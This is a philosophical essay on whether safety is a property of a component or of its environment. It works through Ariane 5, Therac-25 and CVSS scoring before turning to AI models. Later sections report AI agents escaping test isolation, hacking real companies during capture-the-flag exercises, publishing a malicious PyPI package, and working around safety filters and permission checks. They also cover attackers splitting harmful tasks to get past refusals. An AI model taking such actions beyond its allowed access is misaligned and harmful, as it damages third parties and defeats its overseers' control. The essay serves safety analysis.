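The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The official board of inquiry's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck et al., 1996), traced the loss to a unit whose design was almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

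The unit was the inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement and sent the results to the main computer. The rocket carried two, one active and one as a back-up. Before launch, part of the software aligned the unit by working out which way was down and which was north. On earlier Ariane rockets this software kept running for a while after lift-off, so that a late hold in the countdown would not force the launch crew to repeat an alignment lasting 45 minutes or more. The crew had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the new rocket would share software with the earlier ones.

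The failure unfolded in these steps:

1. The alignment software continued to run after lift-off, although its results no longer meant anything.
2. One of its variables, related to horizontal velocity, grew larger than a 16-bit signed integer can represent. The limit is 32,767.
3. The software tried to convert the variable from a 64-bit floating-point number into such an integer. Nothing protected this conversion, so it caused an error.
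4. The active unit shut down. The back-up had done so for the same reason about 0.05 seconds earlier.
5. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements.
6. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
7. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore it apart.

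The same conversion was unprotected on Ariane 4. The programme wanted to keep the unit's computer below 80 percent of its capacity, so engineers protected four of the seven variables at risk and left three unprotected. They reasoned that these three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Ariane 4's path kept the velocity variable within its limit while the alignment software ran, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

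The unit was reliable in the sense that it met its specification, which required it to stop its processor after any such error. The rule also guaranteed a safety property in the logician's sense, since the unit would never continue navigating after detecting an error. The board objected to the rule because it had switched off two healthy units.

Which premise of the derivation is false depends on how one defines E. If E includes an Ariane 4 flight path, the unit was safe in E, at least with respect to this fault, but Ariane 5's flight did not fit E. If E is instead the conditions under which engineers had tested the unit, the flight presumably fitted E, so the component premise was false. The engineers had tested the unit rigorously for environmental factors, beyond what they expected on Ariane 5, but had not simulated Ariane 5's flight path. Nobody had written down an E that would have exposed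 the mismatch. The project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's requirements, and the unit's specification did not list the restrictions on its use.

Engineers could also have found the fault when they simulated complete flights on the ground, but they replaced the real units with software models, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. Lions and colleagues accept that the reasons were technically valid but see a definite risk in assuming that a unit was validated for Ariane 5 because it had been tested on its own or used on Ariane 4. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the real flight path and reproduced the failure.

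This is close to a real case of duplicates in two environments. The two designs were not identical, but the board describes them as "practically the same", particularly in their software. The unit's flight mode also began nine seconds before the countdown's reference time on Ariane 4 and three seconds before it on Ariane 5. These differences do not explain the different results, because both rockets had the unprotected conversion and the board attributes the excessive value to Ariane 5's flight path. An exact copy of the Ariane 4 unit, running its alignment software for as long, would very probably have failed on Ariane 5 too.

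The two units on board were closer to being duplicates, with identical hardware and software, and they also shared an environment. They failed in the same way almost at once. A back-up protects against a random fault in only one unit, but not against a failure that follows from properties and conditions that both units share.

The Therac radiotherapy machines are a similar case. In the 1980s the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, partly because its designers had reused software from the older Therac-20. That software had not hurt anyone on the Therac-20, which had separate hardware interlocks to stop the beam.

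### Leveson's claim about systems

Leveson concludes from accidents of this kind that "safety is a system property, not a component property" (*Engineering a Safer World*, quoted in *System safety engineering*, 2014). She argues this because accidents seldom come from the failure of a single component and usually involve interactions that the designers did not intend. In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, she traces the approach to aerospace engineers who worked on American ballistic missiles in the 1950s.

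If "safety" means being safe in the current environment, the duplicates test supports her. The Ariane unit's own properties did not by themselves determine whether it would lead to the loss of a rocket. But a component can still have safety properties of its own. The heater in the caravan, for example, is safe in the open air because of how it is built.

An obvious objection to Leveson is that some components are more dangerous than others, wherever they are. A bottle of nitroglycerine is more dangerous than a bottle of water, and people who store chemicals would be foolish to ignore this on the grounds that safety belongs to systems. Leveson can reply that the nitroglycerine harms nobody in a well-run store, but the objection compares the two bottles, and her claim needs to allow for the difference between them.

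The notation S(x, E) can be used to compare the safety of two things across a stated class of environments. x is *at least as safe as* y if x is safe in every environment of the class in which y is safe. It is *safer* if there is also an environment in the class where x is safe and y is not. Once the class is fixed, this comparison depends only on what x and y are like. For example, water is safer than nitroglycerine for any ordinary class of places to store a bottle.

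Many pairs of components have no such ranking. For example, one electric lock might open when the power fails while another stays shut. The lock that opens is safer on an office door, because people can escape from a fire, but more dangerous on a tiger's cage. Neither lock is safer across a class of environments that includes both doors. Someone could still rank them by how often people use locks on offices and on tiger cages, but that ranking would depend on facts outside the locks.

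Leveson's claim also depends on what counts as part of the system, since an airliner is itself a component of the air traffic around it. Two identical airliners can differ in whether they are safe in their current surroundings if only one has another aircraft in its path. *Safety III* makes a related point about hospitals, where pacemakers and electronic health records belong to a healthcare system that itself needs designing. Being safe in its current surroundings is intrinsic to a system only if the system contains everything relevant to whether harm results. Leveson insists on including the people and organisations around a machine, which brings a system closer to meeting this condition, but few real systems meet it.

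### Scoring a software flaw with and without its environment

Security engineers already distinguish how severe a flaw is in itself from how severe it is in a particular environment. They rate software and hardware flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), published by FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports security incident teams. The current rules, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), divide the metrics that affect the score into three groups. Base metrics represent a flaw's "intrinsic qualities", which are constant over time and across users' environments. Threat metrics record whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. Environmental metrics record conditions at one user's site, such as defences and the importance of the affected machine.

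The *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, published in January 2026 by CVSS SIG, the group responsible for the system, gives an example in which the same flaw in the same network device receives three different scores depending on how the device is protected. The flaw's Base score is 9.3 because an attacker anywhere on the internet could use it to take complete control of the device. The score falls to 8.7 if a firewall leaves the device open only to attackers on neighbouring networks, and to 7.7 if an intrusion prevention system, which recognises and blocks known attacks, also protects it.

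The work is divided between manufacturer and customer in a way that matches the two premises of the derivation. The manufacturer normally supplies the Base score because it knows the product, and the customer, who knows the site, adds the Environmental metrics. Public databases typically give only Base scores, because their staff cannot know how each customer has set up the product. CVSS SIG also recommends that customers check that a defence works before they lower a score because of it, which amounts to testing the premise about the surroundings.

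Base metrics are not quite intrinsic in the philosophers' sense. FIRST tells analysts to assume a reasonable worst case across the places where people use the product, and the CVSS SIG explains that this case reflects how people typically deploy it. A Base score is therefore more like "safe in E" than like a description of the flaw alone. If people started to deploy the product differently, an analyst might score the same flaw differently.

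The Environmental metrics can also raise a score above the Base score, so a low Base score does not show that a flaw is minor in every environment. FIRST gives the example of a function that normally requires high privileges, meaning that only an administrator can reach it. If the software at one customer's site granted those privileges to everyone without a login, the Environmental metrics would raise the score there.

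FIRST notes that a system may have safety implications because of "how or where it is deployed". The same flaw might only interrupt the menu display on a cafeteria screen but injure someone if the computer controlled an industrial robot. Customers can record a predictable risk of major injury or death in the Environmental metrics, but the Base metrics have no such value. Manufacturers can add an optional note about safety if the product's intended use involves it, but the note does not change the score.

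These scores are conventions and do not settle the philosophical dispute. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from NIST, the American agency that runs the national vulnerability database, warns that CVSS does not measure risk, so the fall from 9.3 to 7.7 does not mean an attack is 17 percent less likely. CVSS rates individual flaws, and a product with no known flaws could still be dangerous. CVSS SIG also declines to strictly separate a flaw's intrinsic context from the protections around it, and lets organisations decide how to count a particular defence.

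## Whether safety can be a property of an AI model

Perfect duplicates are rare outside philosophy, but AI companies routinely make near-perfect ones by loading the same file of model weights onto many computers at once. Although the computers differ, every copy does the same calculation on the same input, apart from small rounding errors.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, as two configurations of one language model "sharing identical model weights". The company's announcement, quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, likewise calls them the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is available to the public and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.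 Claude Security also uses these weights to scan a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggest patches for a person to review.

A request that Fable's safeguards block may therefore get an answer from Mythos. By the duplicates test, whatever makes Fable less useful to an attacker is extrinsic to the weights. However, Anthropic also judges that the model itself could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, and a filter in front of the weights doesn't remove that capability. People who disagree about whether safety is a property of a model disagree partly about which of these facts "safety" should refer to.

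### The phishing email

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask or answer a question about AI safety by considering a model alone. Their main example is a phishing email. It might tell the recipient that a project deadline is urgent and ask them to click on a link. An honest colleague could send exactly the same words. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, and someone who asks a model to write the email doesn't have to show it that page. In premises, the argument is roughly this:

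- The same output can be harmful or harmless, depending on what someone does with it.
- An attacker can ask for the output without revealing what they will do with it.
- So the model cannot tell the harmful requests from the harmless ones, and has to refuse both or answer both.
- Refusing both would block a great deal of legitimate work.
- So the main defences against this kind of misuse must lie outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

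The first premise is enough to show that a model's safety in its actual surroundings is an extrinsic property, since two copies of a model can write the same email, one for a bakery and one for a thief. A model that knew what each user was planning could help the baker and refuse the thief, but it would be safe only where it had that knowledge, so its safety would still depend on its surroundings. The other premises support the practical conclusion about defences.

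Attackers can also make a harmful request look innocent by splitting it into parts. *AI as systems not just models*, an essay based on a lecture by the computer scientist Christopher Potts, describes a 2024 study by Jones and colleagues in which a weaker model without safeguards breaks a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. A stronger model with safeguards then completes them. Each of its answers may be unobjectionable, and the harm comes from combining them.

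Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on its premise about legitimate work. A model that refused to write any email would never write a phishing email, wherever anyone ran it, and this would be a fact about its weights. They accept this, saying that refusing all emails is the only way for a model to avoid writing phishing emails. Such a model would be safe but useless, like the lift controller that never moved the lift. Their argument therefore shows that a *useful* model cannot have this kind of safety.

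The essay is mainly about misuse, and it says its argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and several other failures. It also says that some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful however it is used, and that it is important to train models to refuse requests for it. These cases are exceptions because the request alone is enough to determine that the model should refuse.

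They originally gave non-consensual intimate images as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person shown has consented. It can only refuse to make any intimate images. Many developers accept this restriction, which blocks much less legitimate use than refusing to write any emails would. So whether to rely on the model depends partly on how much legitimate use a refusal would block.

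In April 2025, the two restated the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They object that giving the model more context, such as access to a user's personal information, would create new security risks. They also describe a longer attack, from scanning social media to exploiting compromised accounts with stolen credentials, and claim that none of the steps is inherently malicious. This seems wrong about the last step, which has hardly any innocent purpose outside an authorised security test. They still say they are "not against model alignment", meaning training a model to behave as intended, because it reduces harmful outputs and hinders casual attackers.

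They have since extended the view. The 2025 essay applies it to misaligned AI, which acts against the intentions of its developer or user. In May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* again placed the main defences in society, such as better screening of synthetic biology orders, rather than in limits on which models companies may release.

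By September 2026, AI agents had broken out of several companies' tests, and Kapoor and Narayanan responded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They say new evidence has changed their views on AI safety, but they still argue that alignment alone is not enough. They now pay much more attention to the controls that AI companies put around their own agents, and they want the companies to be liable for what those agents do. They still include the 2024 essay among the foundational ones in *At a glance*, a list of their most important essays.

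### What O'Keefe disputes

Cullen O'Keefe replied to the original essay in May 2024 with *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. By this he means that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the level of the model, while other measures belong at the level of the system or its deployment context. He thinks that choosing between the two kinds of measure takes skill and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful.

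O'Keefe defines "model property" by where people should act to improve safety. Narayanan and Kapoor already agree that safety is sometimes a model property in this sense, because they want developers to train models to refuse certain requests. When they say safety is not a model property, they mean that a question about safety has no definite answer until someone specifies a context. O'Keefe's claim is compatible with that.

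The fact that a property is extrinsic doesn't settle whether to change the object or its surroundings. Weight is extrinsic, but people can reduce their weight by losing mass as well as by going to the Moon. Someone whose key no longer opens the door can recut the key or change the lock. So even if a model's safety depends on its surroundings, changing the model may still be the best way to make it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor present the weakness of model-level measures as a corollary of their claim about what safety is, but this follows only if we also assume that the model lacks information it would need. Conversely, even if training a model to refuse dangerous requests worked very well, that wouldn't make safety intrinsic.

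The two sides therefore seem to disagree mostly about where to act, and in particular about how often the missing context matters. It matters a great deal for emails, but much less for requests for complete instructions for making nerve gas, which hardly anyone has a good reason to want. The question has to be settled separately for each kind of misuse, and developers meanwhile work at both levels. A report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers both kinds of measures, and Anthropic found that adding safety instructions to the text that precedes each conversation on its website improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests.

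### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers have mostly assumed that context matters. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), participants defined safety in different ways but agreed that it depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory, for example, does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the traditional approach "downstream" safety because it assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important precaution may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start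 work.

Developers of general-purpose AI models practise "upstream" safety. They test a model for dangerous capabilities and get experts to try to make it misbehave, then retrain it or add filters, largely without reference to any particular use. The results can be hard to interpret. Engineers in traditional fields may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours, whereas attempts to get past a model's refusals have succeeded tens of percent of the time in some tests. McDermid and colleagues say this looks very far from acceptable, but that whether it is depends on the use. Similarly, a model that can acquire resources to run more copies of itself might enable many kinds of harm, or it might use them to draw cats or look for signs of cancer.

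They still want to use upstream results, and make three main proposals:

- Researchers would compile "deviation classes", general ways in which models depart from what people intended. One might be poor performance when conditions differ from those in the training data. Engineers would then ask what each class could lead to in a particular use, such as whether a car's AI system would misread road signs after crossing from France into Germany.
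- Developers would write a modular safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. It would have separate parts for the general model, the model adapted to a purpose, the whole system and the ethics of using it.
- Regulators would divide the work. A maritime authority would judge AI that plans voyages, for example, while a national AI regulator would study general-purpose models and advise the specialists.

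Deviation classes are the most useful of these for this question. A deviation class describes something like an intrinsic disposition of the model, and the downstream analysis covers whether the environment would trigger that disposition and turn it into harm. The paper calls the idea speculative because it is much easier to say what a pump is deviating from than what a general-purpose model is deviating from.

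They also warn that a component is difficult to analyse without knowing its use. One of them advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle or in various combinations, and covering all the options was more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. That is fair if "safe" means safe in every possible use, but a hospital may be able to show that a general-purpose model is safe for one narrow task.

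Duplicates of a model also create a risk, because they can all make the same mistake. The NSF workshop report contrasts one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all make the same unsafe choice. McDermid and colleagues note that even two different models are likely to share limitations if developers trained them on the same data, so a model that supervises another may miss the errors it is meant to catch. A copy supervising an identical copy would have much the same problem as the back-up unit on Ariane 5, which ran the same software as the main unit and failed in the same way.

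### A danger that travels with the model

A gas heater stays where someone puts it. A system that can act on its own might leave its surroundings or change them, and this is the basis of the best argument that an AI model can be dangerous in itself:

1. The system has aims that would lead it to do serious harm if it had the means.
2. In nearly every realistic environment, it is capable enough to get the means, for instance by breaking into other computers or persuading people to help.
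3. Its aims and capabilities come from its weights, so every copy has them.
4. So every copy is dangerous in nearly every realistic environment.

If the premises are true, where someone first runs the system matters little, because from almost any starting point it can reach a place where it can do harm. Being dangerous in every environment of a fixed class is an intrinsic property, and it would be a mistake to tell people worried about such a system that safety depends on context.

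In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, says that AI agents may not generally remain under human control. To shut down a harmful agent, people would have to trace the harm to it, find the hardware it was running on and force that hardware off, and the hardware might be in a country that wouldn't cooperate. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute a similar pessimism to what they call the superintelligence view, which holds that nobody can reliably prevent an arbitrarily capable AI from acquiring power, so safety has to come from the AI's own aims.

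An incident in July 2026 supports the premise about capability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, which argues that people are losing control of AI agents, reports that about 700 agents took part.

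But this is evidence about only one environment, and apparently a weakly protected one. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and Kapoor and Narayanan maintain that known methods of control would have prevented the incident. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) also points out that the weights never left OpenAI's computers. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves and a true "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By this distinction, the July agents only misbehaved.

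The premise that harmful aims come from the weights is also doubtful for these agents. They attacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them, and they would not have had that aim without the evaluation. The models seem instead to have been disposed to break into other systems *if a task made that useful*. This disposition may well be intrinsic, with the task as its trigger.

A defender of the argument can accept this correction, because many tasks are easier for someone who ignores the rules. In rare cases, Anthropic observed Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks. Together with even rarer cases of agents launched without permission checks, these made up fewer than 0.01 percent of the outputs Anthropic monitored. The company judged that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no independent goal. So a system may be dangerous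 in many environments without harmful aims of its own. But if tasks trigger the danger, people can reduce it by changing which tasks they set and what access they give the system for them.

The main disagreement is over whether capable systems can get the means to do harm in nearly every realistic environment. Narayanan and Kapoor separate a system's capability from its power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". Even if capability is intrinsic, power in their sense also depends on access, tools and other people's defences. Unlike their opponents, they expect society to be able to keep very capable systems from gaining too much power.

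Which environments are realistic can also change. If companies and governments greatly improved their computer security, a model that would have been dangerous almost everywhere in 2026 might later be dangerous in only a few places. It would keep the intrinsic property, because it would still be dangerous in environments like those of 2026, but people would have less reason to worry about it. The argument is therefore valid, and its conclusion may be true of some future system, but nobody can establish that by examining the weights alone.

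### Where the model ends

People also disagree because they mean different things by "the model". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an attempt to review Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not covertly pursue goals of its own. The published argument did not specify whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails. *AI Safety* (2026) allows for both meanings, and adds that a model or agent and the safety measures around it can together be examined as a higher-level system.

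Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are duplicates on some of these boundaries but not on others.

| Component | What its environment includes | Are Fable and Mythos duplicates? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Instructions, tools, filters, access rules, users | Yes |
| Weights with instructions and tools | Filters, access rules, users | Yes, if the instructions and tools match |
| Whole deployed service | Users, the people they target, outside defences | No |

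*AI as systems not just models* calls a model's weights an "inert file sitting on disk" until someone adds at least a prompt and a method for choosing words from the probabilities the model computes. The essay infers that even mathematical ability belongs to the whole system and not to the model. The same model will score differently depending on whether its prompt asks for an immediate answer or step-by-step reasoning, and on whether it can use a calculator.

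This inference is too quick, for a reason the essay itself supplies. It suggests that the score a developer reports for a model *m* is roughly the highest that any system built on it achieves:

reported score of *m* ≈ the maximum of score(*s*), over all systems *s* built on *m*

A system's score depends on its prompt and tools. But the highest score a model can reach across a fixed range of prompts and tools depends only on its weights, so it is intrinsic to them. The same applies to the worst behaviour anyone could get from a model with a fixed set of tools. If the range is instead whatever people have built so far, the maximum can rise when someone invents a new tool, even though the weights haven't changed.

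When the component includes instructions and tools, a harmful instruction is part of the dangerous component. A model instructed to find and attack hospitals is dangerous in most places with a network connection, even if the same weights are helping a student with her homework under different instructions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives this kind of influence as a reason nobody can assess safety apart from the surrounding system and how people use it.

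If the component is taken to be the whole service, Fable's safeguards are intrinsic to Fable. The service may contain more than one model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), its predecessor Fable 5 passed certain risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so the safety of those answers depended on different weights.

Even this boundary does not resolve the phishing email case, because the malicious web page, the recipient and the recipient's email scanner are all outside the service. A wider boundary also makes the verdict apply in fewer settings. If someone stole the weights of Fable 5.1, the thief would get everything that Mythos 5.1's weights can do, without Fable's filters, so a finding that the service was safe would not show whether the stolen copy was safe.

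### A capable model in a sealed test

Developers often test a model's dangerous capabilities in an environment with no route to outside computers. This confinement removes any disposition the model has to harm those computers while it is confined, but leaves any disposition to harm them if it is given a route out, just as packing keeps a glass from breaking when dropped but leaves the glass itself fragile.

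| Disposition | Copy in a sealed test | Copy with internet access |
|---|---|---|
| To attack outside systems if it has a task that makes this useful and a route to them | Yes | Yes |
| To attack outside systems if it has such a task in its present surroundings | No | Yes |

The disposition in the top row is intrinsic, and a developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know about it. The one in the bottom row is extrinsic and matters to anyone whose computers the model might attack during the test.

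However, a model may be able to escape its test environment, whereas a glass can't remove its own packing. The "no" in the table is correct only if the model can't get out, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models did. Those models were disposed to attack outside systems even while they were in the test environment, because the isolation added steps to an attack without preventing it.

Whether a test environment can contain a model depends on both of them, so containment is a joint disposition of the two and can change when either does. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's way of testing was "totally normal" and that people had been doing it for years. In his view, the models had become capable enough for failures in testing to affect real systems. A test environment can therefore lose its power to contain the latest model without itself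 changing, just as the key lost its power to open the door.

Other systems can also weaken the isolation of a test environment. 80,000 Hours reports that the agents in the July incident left access keys in a storage area that other programs shared. Agents that had taken no part in the attack on Hugging Face found the keys during a separate evaluation and used them to gain administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's computers. Identical copies of these agents running the same evaluation a few weeks earlier would have found no keys there.

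## The same AI model tested in different surroundings

Developers sometimes run the same model weights in more than one setting and get different results. Only some of these differences show that safety is extrinsic. If the same actions do harm in one setting and none in another, the cause of the difference is outside the model, so safety in this case is extrinsic. If a model acts differently because it receives different inputs, its behavior reflects one intrinsic disposition responding to different triggers. If a model achieves more with better equipment, the result describes either the model or a larger system, depending on where one draws the boundary of the component.

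### The same actions on an open network

Developers often measure a model's hacking ability with a capture-the-flag exercise. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a test network to find secret information, called the flag. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during such exercises. This happened in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed. In September, Anthropic reported another incident, from January, bringing the total to four incidents and seven runs.

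Irregular, a firm that builds security tests for AI companies, had supplied all the exercises. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected.

One exercise had a fictional target with nearly the same name as a real company. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on the simulated target, came across the real company's website and broke into it. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library most Python programmers install software from, and 15 outside systems ran it. After its intended target had shut down, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's machine.

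Models from other companies also got out of Irregular's tests. Meta said that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in an outside service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, once by guessing a password and twice with login details it found in public files. OpenAI said that a model had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target (quoted in Willison, 2026).

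Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the later disclosures to the same underlying issue as Anthropic's, so these reports are not independent. They show that several companies' models can do this, but not that several test networks failed separately.

To apply the duplicates test, we can compare one of these runs with the run the testers intended. Both would have had the same weights and the same prompt, including the sentence about internet access. That sentence would have been true on the isolated network the testers intended, but it was false in the actual run.

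However, the actions would not have stayed the same for long. On an isolated network, Opus 4.7 would have got no reply from the real company's website and had to try something else. A strict comparison needs a second copy on an exact replica of the internet, where it would get the same replies and do the same things to systems that belonged to nobody. The internal research model wrongly concluded that it was on such a replica. Nobody has built one, so this comparison is a thought experiment. Still, it seems hard to dispute that both copies would act the same way and that only the one on the real internet would hurt anybody.

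Anthropic came closer to a real comparison when it tested the recorded actions from three of the incidents against defences that had been absent during the tests. The classifiers that screen public users' requests for hacking would have blocked all three. Auto mode, a feature of the company's coding product that checks each action before the model carries it out, would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 percent of the internal model's. This comparison varies only the defences and keeps the actions fixed, so it can't show how the models would have reacted to being blocked. In a few follow-up trials, Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

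The attacked organisations' defences also mattered. Irregular says that the real domain in its exercise lacked several common security practices, so it was easy for most leading models to break into. The same attempt on a better-protected company might have achieved nothing.

Irregular also warns that someone may register a domain name after a test's designers have checked that it is unregistered. If a model could reach that domain, the test would become dangerous without any change to the model or the test network.

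Harm required both an open network and a model that searched beyond its target. According to Irregular, most runs of the exercise stayed inside the simulation even though the internet was available, and such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

### Signs that the targets were real

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it believed the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It withdrew this account in September because that account relied on what the models said they believed. Anthropic now attributes their behaviour partly to recklessness and partly to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

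The models had many signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 noted early on that the protections on PyPI's registration page "[smelled] like the REAL internet", then decided one step later that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the original had clearly done so in about 1 percent of its steps. The internal model spent a long time testing whether its internet was real. It took 31 percent of the evidence from that period as a sign that the internet was real, while a separate copy took 66 percent that way.

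Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the January incident, had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this. It tried to abandon the task seven more times before the run ended, and between these attempts it broke into an outside system that it described as part of the exercise.

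Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports Google's statement that Gemini stopped each time it worked out that it had entered a real company's system, and that Google does not regard the incidents as misalignment. Google may be right, but Anthropic said much the same about its own models in July and changed its mind after studying the transcripts more closely. NPR (2026) reported that Meta declined to give more details of what its model had done. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

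The models could have known that their targets were real, and a model with better dispositions would have stopped in the same surroundings. So even though safety is extrinsic, the models bear some responsibility for the outcome. If they had had no way of knowing, one could blame the network alone.

Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the model had internet access there on purpose. The test shows a model misusing access it was meant to have, so it doesn't provide a contrast between an intended network and an actual one.

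### The same model given different evidence

Anthropic also tested whether different evidence would have changed what the models did. Its researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, edited text the model had received or written, and had the same model resume from there many times. The table gives results for two models. For Opus 4.7, "continued" means that it took some action on the real company's website. For the internal model, it means not backing off within ten turns of recognising a real company's name.

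| Model | What the researchers changed | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a domain record showing a business several years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |
| Internal model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| Internal model | Made the company look fictional | 100% |
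| Internal model | Added a thought that the target was real | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so further proof made almost no difference. Permission did matter, and after the notice on the site, nearly all its remaining actions were only reading pages or data.

Mythos 5 was harder to influence. When the researchers added signs of a real system just before it settled on its plan, it said in about 88 percent of continuations that the target might be real, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of continuations.

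Identical copies of a model do the same calculation on the same input, so copies that reliably behave differently in two places must have received different inputs. The large changes in behaviour in these experiments therefore don't show that the model's dispositions depend on its surroundings.

A different input is a different trigger, or circumstance of manifestation. Every copy of Opus 4.7 was disposed throughout to attack a reachable site with the right name and to stop if an operator prohibited the attack. Similarly, a driver who slows down for speed cameras but not elsewhere has the same disposition wherever she is on the road, and anyone who wants to know how she drives needs to know both parts of it.

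On a non-rigid reading, only the copy without the operator's note has a disposition to attack. But the intrinsic disposition and the two inputs already explain this difference, so the experiment is not evidence for an extrinsic disposition.

Copies of a model behave the same way if they receive exactly the same text, whether it comes from a real network or a simulated one. Behavioural tests alone therefore cannot detect the extrinsic part of the model's safety, which is the part that depends on its environment.

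In one of the edits in the table, the researchers added a thought that the target was real, which changed the model's own reasoning rather than its surroundings. When they added a neutral thought instead, the internal model backed off in 14 percent of continuations, up from 5.5 percent, so part of any change may come from the interruption itself.

A model's earlier output is part of its input, which makes the trigger harder to specify. Mythos 5 stopped 90 percent of the time when the researchers reminded it of the limits of its task immediately before a harmful step, but only 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects momentum, in which a model continues a course of action mainly because it has already begun it. If so, the model could look obedient in a test of a few turns, but "safe in E" would be false of it if E included 30-hour runs.

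These experiments have several weaknesses. They start in the middle of transcripts in which the model had often already misbehaved. For longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the network's replies. Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the results and could not check all of them by hand. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates, which seems right.

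### A test that looks like a test

To avoid starting from a damaged transcript, Anthropic built a full simulation in which the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. These actions included breaking into a third party's system and deceiving a person, but all the third parties and people were simulated. The runs therefore also illustrate that harm depends on the environment, since many of the actions would have been crimes on a real network.

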